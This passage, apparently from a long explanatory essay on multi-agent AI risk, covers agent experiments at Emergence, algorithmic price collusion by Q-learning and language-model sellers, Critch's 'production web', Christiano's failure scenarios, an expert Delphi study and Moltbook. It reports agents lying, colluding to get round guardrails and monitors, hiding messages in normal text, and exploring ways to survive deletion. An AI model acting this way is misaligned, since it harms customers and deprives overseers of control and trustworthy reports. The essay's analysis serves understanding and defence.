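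The percentages are also hard to interpret. Andrea Baronchelli, who has spent twenty years studying how groups settle on shared words, assessed the report soon after it appeared. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, notes that some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon that did not clearly refer to anything. The jargon may have meant as little to the agents as to the researchers. Researchers could test this by removing the messages that contain it and checking whether the agents that would have received them behave differently.

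Emergence ran each world only once. The ten agents in a world copy one another, so together they amount to one observation of how a group develops. The gap between Gemini and Mistral may reflect a lasting difference between the models, or just what one agent happened to write on the first day. Linguists who studied the conversations found that agents used less slang when different models took part (Downes, 2026, *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*), but the same caution applies to this finding. If it held up, mixing models would help keep messages readable as well as make collusion harder.

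Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* presents the platform as a research tool, but the company also sells agent systems to businesses, so it gains from publicity and from customers who believe that agents need expert handling. This is a good reason for someone else to repeat the runs, though not to dismiss the figures.

Emergence also reported misbehaviour. Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, writes that agents can "easily" team up to get around safety restrictions, although eight single runs are too few to show how easily. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn relays further details from Bloomberg in *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*. The company staged phishing attacks and spread false information in the worlds. In one scenario, agents believed other agents' false story without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When agents thought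 people might end the experiment, they explored ways to survive deletion.

The vote is an example of coordination risk, since the agents did harm by trusting one another too much, without seeking power. The interest in surviving deletion matters more for the five-step argument, because overseers would not want agents to have this aim and several agents might share it. But exploring ways to survive deletion is much easier than surviving it. The researchers also understood the agents' plans well enough to describe them, so the strange dialects did not conceal the plans.

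Many headlines treated the unfamiliar language as an attempt at secrecy. The title of Fernández de Lis's article describes agents shutting humans out. Euronews used the headline *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026), but its summary describes shorthand, new word meanings and up to half of the messages becoming unintelligible to people, with no attempt to hide anything. Baronchelli points out that the study did not show agents creating an entirely new language or deliberately hiding their conversations. Bloomberg did report that agents tried to conceal their activities, but agents can do that by lying in plain English.

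### Slang, hidden messages and exchanges without words

Investigators can usually decode slang because the strange words are in the record. They can look up where a phrase first appeared, see what agents did after reading it, or ask an agent to explain it. This takes time, and the explanation may be wrong, but the strange words at least show which messages the monitor has failed to understand.

Research has shown that language models can exchange messages deliberately hidden in text that looks normal. A monitor that checks only for odd language would miss them, so a transcript in fluent English does not prove that people know everything the agents have told one another.

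Agents might also communicate without words. Models represent information internally as long lists of numbers, and engineers can connect models so that they pass these numbers to each other directly. People would then have no text to read. Schmidt Sciences mentions research on translating models' internal states into ordinary language, but overseers would have to trust the translation. Unlike slang, this kind of communication requires someone to build the connection, so a company can decide not to build it.

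### What unreadable messages do to oversight

Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, distinguishes between being able to observe agents and being able to understand them, in a remark quoted in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026). When agents' messages are unreadable, people can still watch the agents and stop them, but may no longer know when to stop them or what to repair afterwards.

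If the agents at the accounting firm had written their notes about the checker in a private shorthand, the manager would still have received the client's complaint, found the padded attachments and been able to switch everything off. But she might not have understood how the agents had fooled the checker, and when she restarted them, she could not have been sure that the trick was gone. If the first visible effect of a scheme were serious damage, readable messages might have been her only early warning.

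A monitor could raise an alarm for every message it cannot read, but this works only if such messages are rare. If agents exchange 10,000 messages a day and 0.1% are unreadable, people have ten to check. At the rate in the Gemini world, they would have about 5,500 and would soon ignore the alarm. Slang that hides nothing can therefore weaken oversight by making the few messages that matter harder to spot.

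Schmidt Sciences suggests judging readability by whether a person could take over from one of the agents. A company could test this by regularly asking an employee to continue an agent's work from its messages alone. If the employee could not, the company could restart the agents without their accumulated shorthand, or penalise unreadable messages in training, as Facebook's researchers in effect did. Both options add expense because full sentences take more time and computing power than shorthand. Gibberlink's developers wanted to avoid that expense, so companies under pressure to save money may also let readability decline.

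Language that people cannot read makes the fourth step, failure of oversight, more likely, but it does not give agents a common aim, which is the second step. Facebook's bots drifted from English while competing for the same books, hats and balls, and each was pursuing the score that the researchers had given it. Shared shorthand can help a group pursue an existing aim more efficiently. Baronchelli thinks the abbreviated messages of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 helped them organise their attack but did not cause it.

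Baronchelli's own experiments suggest a different way for a group to acquire a common tendency. He and his colleagues had language models try in pairs to agree on shared conventions, with no leader and no view of the whole group. The group sometimes developed a bias that its members did not have individually, and in later work, changing the number of agents could strengthen or reverse the bias. The bias arose from repeated contact and did not require a secret language, though a preference for one convention is far from a desire for power.

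## AI sellers that fix prices without seeking power

Agents can cooperate against people's interests without using any language, secret or otherwise. Price-fixing is the clearest example. Two sellers that keep prices high make their customers pay more, but neither needs power over anyone, and each may be trying to make a profit, as its owner asked.

Suppose two AI agents sell the same umbrella on a website. In explicit collusion, one messages the other to propose that both charge £20, and the other accepts. In tacit collusion, they exchange no messages and only see each other's public prices. One raises its price to £20 and waits, and the other follows. Whenever one drops to £18, the other matches it the next morning, so both soon stop cutting prices.

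A monitor that reads messages can catch two AI sellers that fix prices by messaging each other, and closing their channel would end the talks. If two sellers coordinate through their prices alone, there are no messages for the monitor to read, and sellers cannot hide prices from rivals without hiding them from customers too.

### When undercutting does not pay

Tacit collusion can last because the sellers meet repeatedly. In each period, a seller earns πC if both charge the high price, πD if it undercuts while the other does not, and πN if both compete. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a seller gives to the next period's profit relative to this period's. Suppose both sellers follow a rule called grim trigger, under which each charges the high price until the other undercuts, then competes forever.

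A seller that keeps colluding earns πC + δπC + δ²πC and so on, which adds up to πC/(1 − δ). A seller that undercuts earns πD once and πN in every later period, which adds up to πD + δπN/(1 − δ). Collusion lasts if

πC/(1 − δ) ≥ πD + δπN/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (πD − πC)/(πD − πN).

If πC = 10, πD = 16 and πN = 6, collusion holds only if δ is at least 6/10, or 0.6. Undercutting earns a seller an extra 6 once but costs it 4 in every later period. At δ = 0.9, colluding is worth 100 and undercutting only 70. At δ = 0.5, colluding is worth 20 and undercutting 22, so a seller would undercut.

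When the condition holds, sellers can keep colluding, but they won't necessarily start. Competing forever is also stable, so two sellers that begin by competing need some way to reach the high price.

### Programs that learned to charge more

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple pricing programs would learn to collude by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much profit each price is likely to bring in each situation. A program usually picks the price with the best estimate, occasionally tries a random one, and updates the table after seeing the result. The programs chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous period's prices. They could not communicate, and they were given no instructions to collude and no information about how customers would respond.

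The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0% for full competition to 100% for a monopoly. Over 1,000 sessions, two sellers averaged 85%, three averaged 64% and four averaged 56%. The researchers then forced one of two sellers to cut its price for one period. The other cut its own price in response, and both usually returned to the old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. The programs also responded to the discount factor, δ, roughly as theory predicts. Grim trigger requires a δ of about 0.4 in this market, and the average fell to 16% when δ was 0.35.

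Later work casts doubt on the idea that threats kept these prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers and got the same high prices and the same reaction to a forced price cut. However, in 960 of the pairs, a seller also cut its price when the researchers forced its partner to *raise* its own. The researchers then calculated the most profitable way for each seller to exploit its partner, assuming the partner kept its learned strategy. Undercutting the partner in this way would have raised a seller's profits by 17.5% on average, but the programs had never learned how.

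When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers from different training runs, coordination fell by 80%. The programs had learned a habit that worked with one partner. This makes them easier to break up than a real cartel, but the breakup may not last. Calvano and colleagues had also swapped partners but let the programs keep learning. Profits fell from 85% to about 20% on their scale, then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

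The original training was very slow, typically taking hundreds of thousands of periods. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique in *Management Science*, finds that Q-learning reaches collusion only on timescales too long to matter to a firm. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) mentions a market where prices change about once an hour, so a million periods would take 114 years. More advanced learning programs in the same paper sometimes colluded much sooner, and language models can start with almost no training in the market.

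### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 in the kind of market Calvano and colleagues had used. Two agents set prices for 300 periods. Each saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents could not send messages, and nobody told them that their rival was an AI.

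The researchers instructed the AI sellers to earn the highest possible long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. One version of the instructions repeated that profit came first, and the other included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. The researchers ran each version 21 times, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The first version led to much higher prices, with profits close to those of a monopoly. A manager could write either version without thinking about collusion, so it would be hard to prevent collusion by regulating instructions.

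The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers went back to early points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. The 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2. Unlike the Q-learning programs, these models were cautious without a long history with one partner. They presumably picked up the caution in training, so models from other companies may share it.

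*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied a Cournot market, in which sellers choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms could each make two goods. The researchers looked for market division, where each firm largely leaves one good to the other, and compared it with what competing firms would do in the same position. The agents saw the market's history but exchanged no messages. They were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each model was paired with a copy of itself and with each of the others. The researchers did 90 runs under each of three sets of rules.

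| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written ban in the agents' instructions | 44.4% |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% |

The written ban made so little difference that chance could explain it, and GPT-5 Mini's average collusion score rose. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of copies, which is evidence against the idea that mixing models prevents collusion. This doesn't fully test Drexler's approach, though, because Drexler would also give the models opposed tasks, and these two sellers both gained from the same arrangement.

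A simple program imposed the penalties based on quantities and market shares, not on what the agents wrote. The penalty should be large enough that pS is at least πC − πN, the extra profit from collusion, where p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty and S is the size of the penalty. In the earlier example, collusion earns an extra 4 per period, so with a 10% chance of detection the penalty has to be at least 40. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, so it mostly corrected agents after they had set off the detector. It also penalised the same patterns that the researchers used to score collusion. Some agents may just have learned to stay below its thresholds.

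### Deals that need a channel

The sellers described so far could not send messages. Language models that can sometimes propose a price-fixing deal. In February 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to its rivals in Vending-Bench, a simulation of vending machine businesses. This was explicit collusion, and anyone reading the messages could have spotted it. But the experiments with sellers that couldn't communicate suggest that blocking the messages might not have been enough to lower prices.

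The secret-channel tests in *Colosseum* involved teammates dividing up work, such as software jobs, rather than rival sellers. Across all 19 models, the channel raised the AI judges' collusion scores by an average of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 5, a statistically significant increase, but it did not reliably give the two agents using it an advantage. *Colosseum* uses the term "collusion on paper" for agents that plan a scheme in their messages but often fail to carry it out. A monitor that only reads messages would therefore flag some schemes that are never carried out, and it would miss tacit collusion, which agents carry out without discussing it.

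In *Colosseum*, auditing the agents' private messages did significantly reduce collusion. Limits on what agents could do also helped. In a simulated hospital where researchers told some agents to collude, groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than groups of ordinary departments, which had few ways to affect the outcome.

### From high prices to loss of control

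Price-fixing by AI sellers fits only part of the five-step argument. The sellers interact through their prices, and together they can earn profits that neither could earn alone. But their shared aim is much less worrying than the one the argument requires. Nobody ordered them to keep prices high together, but doing so served the aim their owners had set. A seller that pursues profit in one market has no obvious reason to seek power over the people in it.

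Oversight is difficult because each owner sees only part of what is happening. An owner who inspects its own agent finds that it is making money, as instructed. In a report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. Competition authorities, however, can examine all the sellers in a market at once. Calvano and colleagues point out that courts can demand a pricing program and test it in a replica of the market, which they cannot do with a human manager.

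Authorities have shown some willingness to act. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) mentions a lawsuit against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, and a US Senate bill on algorithmic collusion. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Tacit collusion is harder to prove because high prices can have innocent causes. Fish and colleagues cite research in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others. Collusion would explain this, but so would software that better judges what customers will pay. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), researchers still dispute how serious a threat self-learning programs pose.

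These sellers did not reach the last step, lasting power. None of them resisted an attempt to change its prices or switch it off. An owner can reset a price in seconds, and an authority can keep fining an owner who refuses. Price-fixing by AI sellers is a coordination risk that could cost customers a lot of money, but people can take back anything the sellers gain from it.

The same logic could cause more harm among agents whose job is to watch one another. In the earlier example, two agents could report each other for cheating, and each received 5 if both stayed silent, 6 if it alone reported and 1 if both reported. If they meet repeatedly and each can see what the other did, silence can last whenever δ is at least (6 − 5)/(6 − 1), or 0.2, even if they aren't copies and never communicate. Raising the reward for reporting alone to 20 raises the threshold to about 0.79. Switching off any agent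 that another reports would discourage silence even more, because the reported agent could not retaliate.

Companies could also keep the agents from remembering earlier encounters, as Drexler suggests. Calvano and colleagues found that pricing programs without memory made only modest extra profits. Removing memory is not a complete safeguard, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite other programs that reached high prices without being able to punish anyone. Companies could check more directly by planting known violations and counting how many the agents report. This check relies on what agents do, as did the program that fined the Cournot sellers, so it works even if the agents never send a message.

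## An economy of AI systems that nobody steers

When AI sellers fix prices, customers pay more and a court can measure the overcharge, which gives authorities grounds to act. Those grounds would be weaker if AI systems ran most companies and sold people nearly everything more cheaply than before. Some researchers think people could passively lose control of such an economy, even if no AI system plotted against them.

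### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes how such an economy might arise in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, technology companies sell software that analyzes a firm's finances, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that leave decisions to people fall behind, so nearly every industry automates.

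In Critch's scenario, automated companies can negotiate faster and handle more deals at once. Those in construction, materials, property and utilities begin trading mainly with one another and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this network the production web, which can eventually run without any outside company. One company in the web develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines replace most of the web's human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

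People enjoy the cheap goods. But banks run by people are too slow for the web of companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records needed for an audit. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. Antitrust lawsuits fail because they require proof of harm to consumers, and consumers are paying low prices.

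Each company's goal is roughly to maximise production in its industry. While the companies need people's cooperation, they make things people want. Once they no longer need it, less and less of what they do benefits anyone. By the time everybody sees the problem, the companies' sites are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humanity dies out.

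### Why replacing one company would not stop it

Critch compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. He calls such a process robust because it survives interference with any one participant, and agent-agnostic because it does not depend on who does which part.

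Competition keeps the production web going in the same way. Suppose the board of a steel company becomes worried and insists that a person approve every deal. The company's customers would move to faster suppliers, which would grow to fill the gap. Shutting the company down would have the same effect, as would replacing its software with a version that gives more weight to human welfare but produces less.

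Human review could slow automated companies considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that two such companies need ten minutes to agree a deal, and each deal depends on the one before. They could complete 52,560 deals in a year without review, but only about 360 if a person took a day to approve each one. Reviewing one deal in a hundred would raise the total to about 21,500, which is 41% of what rivals without any review could complete. Real companies can work on many deals at once, so waiting would usually slow them less than this.

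Critch tells the story in several versions to show that the details matter little.

| Version | Jobs that companies automate first | What banks do | What governments do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Fall behind, and companies bypass them | Lose track of the companies |
| 1b | Engineering | Same as 1a | Same as 1a |
| 1c | Management | Some automate and keep the business | Demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and stricter ones relax theirs or fall behind |

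All three versions end in extinction, but Critch wrote the endings, so their similarity is not evidence that real economies would be equally hard to redirect. One development to look for, based on the stories, is companies dropping human review because their rivals have dropped it.

If they do, making individual AI systems safer would not be enough. Critch also wants to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and create ways for companies to cooperate. He does not think all robust processes are bad, and he supports a proposal for a market in which regulators compete to find the best ways of managing AI risks.

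### What communication adds

Messages between agents have a limited role in the production web. They travel through approved channels, and most would be ordinary offers, orders and invoices. They let machines do business faster than people can follow, so waiting for human approval becomes expensive. Competition then gives companies a reason to stop requiring that approval.

If agents could not contact one another, companies would still gain from automating their internal work, but people would have to carry every offer between companies and would see every deal. Restricting communication would therefore slow the process. If agents could communicate freely but their companies had no rivals, a board could let decisions wait a day for approval and lose little, so reducing competition would remove the main reason for the process.

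The production web does not require the second step of the five-step argument, a common aim that overseers did not set. The agents can communicate with one another, together they can run an economy, and people cannot keep up with them. Their power lasts because people depend on what they produce. The price-fixing sellers never gained such lasting power, though the production web is only a fictional example of it.

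Communication matters more in a faster version of the story. Automated trading organisations grow from a handful to a worldwide economy in about a year, and win people over with free houses and cars. Three of them agree to divide the Earth among themselves to avoid a conflict, a form of collusion that would be hard to arrange without messages. Armed drones also visit heads of state to press them to give up nuclear weapons, so the loss of control is no longer purely passive.

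### Christiano's slow drift and sudden breakdown

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a related danger in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. The first part of the essay argues that people can train AI systems to improve things they can easily measure, but that what they care about is often harder to measure. A police force can reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it, and a company can raise its profits by manipulating its customers. Christiano expects that as AI systems get better at improving such figures, more of the improvement will come from deception and manipulation. He also expects that people who sense something is wrong will struggle to correct it, because they will rely on similar systems for information and advice.

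Critch's story depends on competition between companies, but this drift could happen inside a single government department with no rivals. It also doesn't require agents to communicate with one another.

The second part of the essay describes a sudden breakdown. Training may produce some systems that seek influence, since performing well is a good way to gain it. These systems behave well while that serves them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few systems to fail. Their failures cause other systems to fail, until so many have stopped doing what people need that people cannot recover.

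Such a breakdown could spread through messages, for example when one system acts on false data from another. But systems with similar training might fail together without exchanging anything, so cutting their connections would contain only some of the damage. Unlike the slow drift, this breakdown involves systems with aims of their own, so it is closer to active loss of control.

### When institutions stop needing people

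Nobody steers today's economy either, yet most people do not think they have lost control to it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they could not function without them, and that this dependence might change.

Companies need workers, who can strike, and customers, who can shop elsewhere. If AI does most of the work, wages no longer give people much influence over what companies make. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that gets most of its money from AI companies can ignore its citizens, as some governments funded by oil revenue do. Automated forces would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Culture has also depended on people to create ideas and pass them on. When AI systems do more of both, ideas that are bad for people may spread more easily.

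These changes can reinforce one another. AI companies can use their wealth to influence laws, and a government that depends on their taxes has reason to protect them. AI-generated media may make the arrangement seem normal. If a country tried to fix only one of these problems, the others might undo its work.

People may keep their influence even when their labour is no longer needed. Most retired people do no paid work, but legal rights still allow them to vote, own property and draw pensions. However, those rights depend on judges, police officers and taxpayers who are still needed. If machines replaced them too, the example of retired people would be much less reassuring.

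### Whether owners and governments would step in

Christiano doubted Critch's production web story. When it was published, he asked why companies whose AI systems were loyal to shareholders would end up ruining those shareholders. He argued that a loyal automated chief executive could produce as much as its rivals and give the proceeds to its owners, and that it would warn the board if it saw a disaster coming.

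Critch answered that the board might already have chosen speed over such conversations. In this scenario, the automated chief executive at first consults the board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board holds fewer of them, even though the system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like all the others to slow down too, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law can hinder.

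Christiano thought such a chief executive was misaligned. A system that keeps its owners satisfied day to day while moving further from what they really want is, to him, a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. The two men disagreed partly about how to use the word "aligned" and partly about how much it costs a company to keep serving people.

Christiano thinks companies that spend some of their income on people would lose very little ground to rivals that spend less. Suppose a company's growth rate is proportional to the share of its income that it reinvests. Its owners spend 5% on themselves and reinvest 95%, while its rivals reinvest 99%. By the time the rivals have grown 10,000-fold, the company has grown 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900-fold, so its size relative to theirs is still 69% of what it was at the start. At that rate, competition would take a very long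 time to eliminate companies that spend something on people.

This calculation assumes that owners only have to tell the system what to do with the profits. If they have to check its decisions one at a time, the penalty could be closer to that in the ten-minute deals example. Christiano's objection is therefore strong only if people can trust AI systems between instructions. Current systems do not inspire that much trust. The AI sellers that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested colluded almost as often with instructions forbidding it as without them.

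Governments could also intervene. A few of them control most of the world's wealth and military power, and they have regulated companies and invaded countries over much smaller threats than extinction. Another critic of the production web argued that honest AI advisers would tell leaders where events were heading. The leaders could then force a slowdown. The major powers are few enough to reach an agreement, and they have already managed to avoid destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

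Critch was less confident that countries would restrain themselves. In 2021, he gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would keep relaxing their control over AI this century until humanity died out. He thought a world takeover by a single power was less likely, at no more than about 3%. Both figures are one researcher's guesses.

Leaders may also get bad advice about military risks from an AI system that is excellent at economics and engineering, and they may not notice because its other work impressed them. Critch describes a "flash war" between two countries that deter each other with automatic retaliation. One detection system malfunctions, and the response kills everyone. In another version, people make the final decision, but they rely on false information from the faulty system and the result is the same. In either case, courts and voters would have no time to act.

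In a slower crisis, governments would have time to intervene, but the longer they waited, the more damage intervention would do. Switching off a tenth of the economy might cause a recession, while switching off nine-tenths might leave people without food. The objection that governments can step in is most convincing early on, but that is also when the harm is hardest to see and cheap goods make the companies popular.

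### The Delphi study

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

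For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new precautions, then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones. One of the 24 risks, "multi-agent risks", covered conflict, collusion and failures that spread through groups of agents. Of the 272 experts, 109 claimed expertise in it.

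Multi-agent risks ranked below the five most severe, which were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. They were also outside the top five when experts of all specialties chose the three risks that concerned them most. Even so, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from multi-agent risks, with practical precautions in place, was between 5% and 10%.

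That figure is the estimated chance of a catastrophe, not of losing control. A catastrophe in the study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or some comparable harm. A crash caused by trading agents could qualify even if people switched the agents off the same afternoon. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against adding up the risks' probabilities because the risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in a risk may be unusually worried about it, and that experts tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a record of accuracy do.

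The experts' ratings give Critch some support. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5, and the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 16.6% if nobody took new precautions. But the category covered AI developers and states racing one another, while the production web also depends on competition among ordinary companies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that safeguards on AI models alone may not solve problems caused by competition or by replacing human labour, and suggests measures such as competition policy and labour protections.

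In their written comments, the experts disagreed about whether multi-agent risk is a separate danger. One called it "more a catalyst of other risks" and expected existing remedies to work. For example, developers could make agents more transparent if they invent their own languages, and put better controls on each system if agents coordinate cyberattacks. Another expert was less worried about the first very powerful AI than about many such systems working together, dividing up tasks and acting faster than people could respond. A third feared that people would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to switch them off to find out what had gone wrong.

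Saeri and colleagues chose these comments to illustrate different lines of reasoning, so they do not show how many experts took each side. The disagreement matters in practice because fixing each agent should remove most of the danger if groups of agents only amplify other risks, but not if the danger comes from how the agents interact.

In an earlier survey, *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists consistently gave high ratings to research on interactions among AI systems. The survey multiplied a topic's importance by how much progress researchers could expect to make on it. Its results need not contradict the Delphi ranking, because multi-agent risk could be a very promising subject for research without being the most severe danger.

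The Delphi ranking is also weak evidence of how experts would rate the production web as a whole. An expert who feared it could have counted it under competitive dynamics, the centralisation of power, loss of human agency or multi-agent risks. The five-year limit would have excluded much of a decline that took decades. The experts finished answering in November 2025, months before OpenAI's agents organised themselves on a hidden message board.

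## Moltbook, the social network where AI agents talked of overthrowing people

On 28 January 2026, two months after the Delphi experts gave their last answers, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site where people could read but only AI agents were supposed to post. It worked like Reddit, with forums on different topics, comments and votes. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* reports that within days, agents claimed to be creating hidden forums, inventing secret languages and planning a "total purge" of humanity.

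### How the agents joined and what they wrote

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program by the developer Peter Steinberger that connects a language model to the owner's computer. The resulting agent can open files, send emails and use messaging apps. Huamani (2026) writes in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that Schlicht wanted his own agent to do more than answer emails, so he and the agent built a site where bots could spend their spare time. Schlicht said he wrote none of the site's code himself.

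An owner told their agent to register and was then supposed to claim it with a post on X. The agent ran on a schedule, usually every four hours or more. Each time, it read some posts, decided whether to write anything and went dormant again. Its personality came from a text file called SOUL.md, in which the owner could describe any character.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered in the first 72 hours. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, after five days the site claimed 1.5 million agents, which had posted about 124,000 times in nearly 15,000 forums. That is one post for every twelve agents, so at least eleven in twelve had never posted.

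The religion appeared on the second day, when a post announced that the Church of Molt was open and that 63 "Prophet seats" remained. Its followers called themselves Crustafarians, after the lobster theme that OpenClaw had used since it was called Moltbot. They soon had five tenets and a scripture, the Book of Molt. Other agents posted manifestos declaring humanity obsolete.

Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was the most incredible thing resembling a science-fiction takeoff that he had seen recently. A few days later he called it a "dumpster fire" and advised people not to run the software on their computers. The British software developer Simon Willison called it the "most interesting place on the internet".

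### Who was speaking

*Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that the site's database was open to anyone on the internet. The database listed about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Nothing limited how many agents one person could register, and Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had directed his own agent to register a million. If those accounts were part of the 1.5 million, the other owners averaged about 30 each.

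The site also had no way to check that an account belonged to an AI, and a person could post as an agent with a simple web request. Outsiders could even edit other accounts' posts until Wiz helped Moltbook fix the flaw early on 1 February. But readers cannot tell from the number of owners alone whether people or agents chose the words, because one person can run 88 agents and let them all write what they like.

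Some of the most alarming posts seem to have been advertising. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies dangers from AI, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He traced two to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist.

Ning Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to identify autonomous agents by when they posted. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals unless a person tells it to post at other times. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours give a ratio of about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, with the same average, give about 1.3. Li treated a ratio below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence.

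The data covered 226,938 posts over two weeks, and 9,838 agents had posted often enough to classify. By this measure, 15.3% of these agents were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

These cut-offs probably miss many autonomous agents. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability q each time. The ratio is then √(1 − q), so the agent counts as autonomous only if it posts more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. OpenClaw also runs on people's own computers, and long gaps while a laptop is off could push the ratio above 1 without any human prompting. The cut-offs can also wrongly classify an agent as autonomous if a person dictates its opinions in SOUL.md and then lets it post on a regular schedule.

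Other signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, showed no link to the timing. Ning Li therefore relied on an outage in early February, when the site was offline for about 44 hours and every agent needed a new login. But the paper says in one place that human-influenced agents returned first and in another that autonomous agents did.

*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) reached nearly the opposite estimate, that people steered only 15–20% of active posters and most of the others were fully autonomous. It relied on posting patterns and what agents' profiles disclosed. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which drew on 61 days of data, concluded that it was impossible to determine whether a given agent was autonomous, which is the safest conclusion when estimates differ this much.

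Ning Li also looked for the first author of each popular theme and measured how common the theme was before and after the outage.

| Theme | First author's timing | Share before outage | Share after outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My human" (an agent's owner) | Unclassified | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | 0.75% | 0.48% |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51% | 0.18% |
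| Hostility to humanity | Mixed | 0.43% | 0.06% |

Li interprets the declines as evidence that these themes depended on people prompting them. But "my human", a phrase from the site's own instructions to agents, declined more steeply than Crustafarianism did. The novelty may instead have worn off, or spam may have crowded the themes out. The table does show that hostility to humanity was rare even before the outage, appearing in fewer than one post in 200.

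### Whether the agents influenced one another

Agents can post on the same site without affecting one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for such effects in 290,251 posts and about 1.8 million comments from before 9 February. They first checked whether agents learned from votes, by comparing each agent's next ten posts with its most and least popular recent posts. The new posts showed no tendency to resemble the popular ones more, and the results were almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

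They then compared the posts each agent wrote before and after commenting on someone else's post. On average, the later posts were no closer in meaning to that post than the earlier ones. The most influential accounts also changed from day to day, so no lasting leaders emerged. Finally, the researchers published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 drew any comments, and only one drew recommendations of real accounts or posts, which disagreed with each other.

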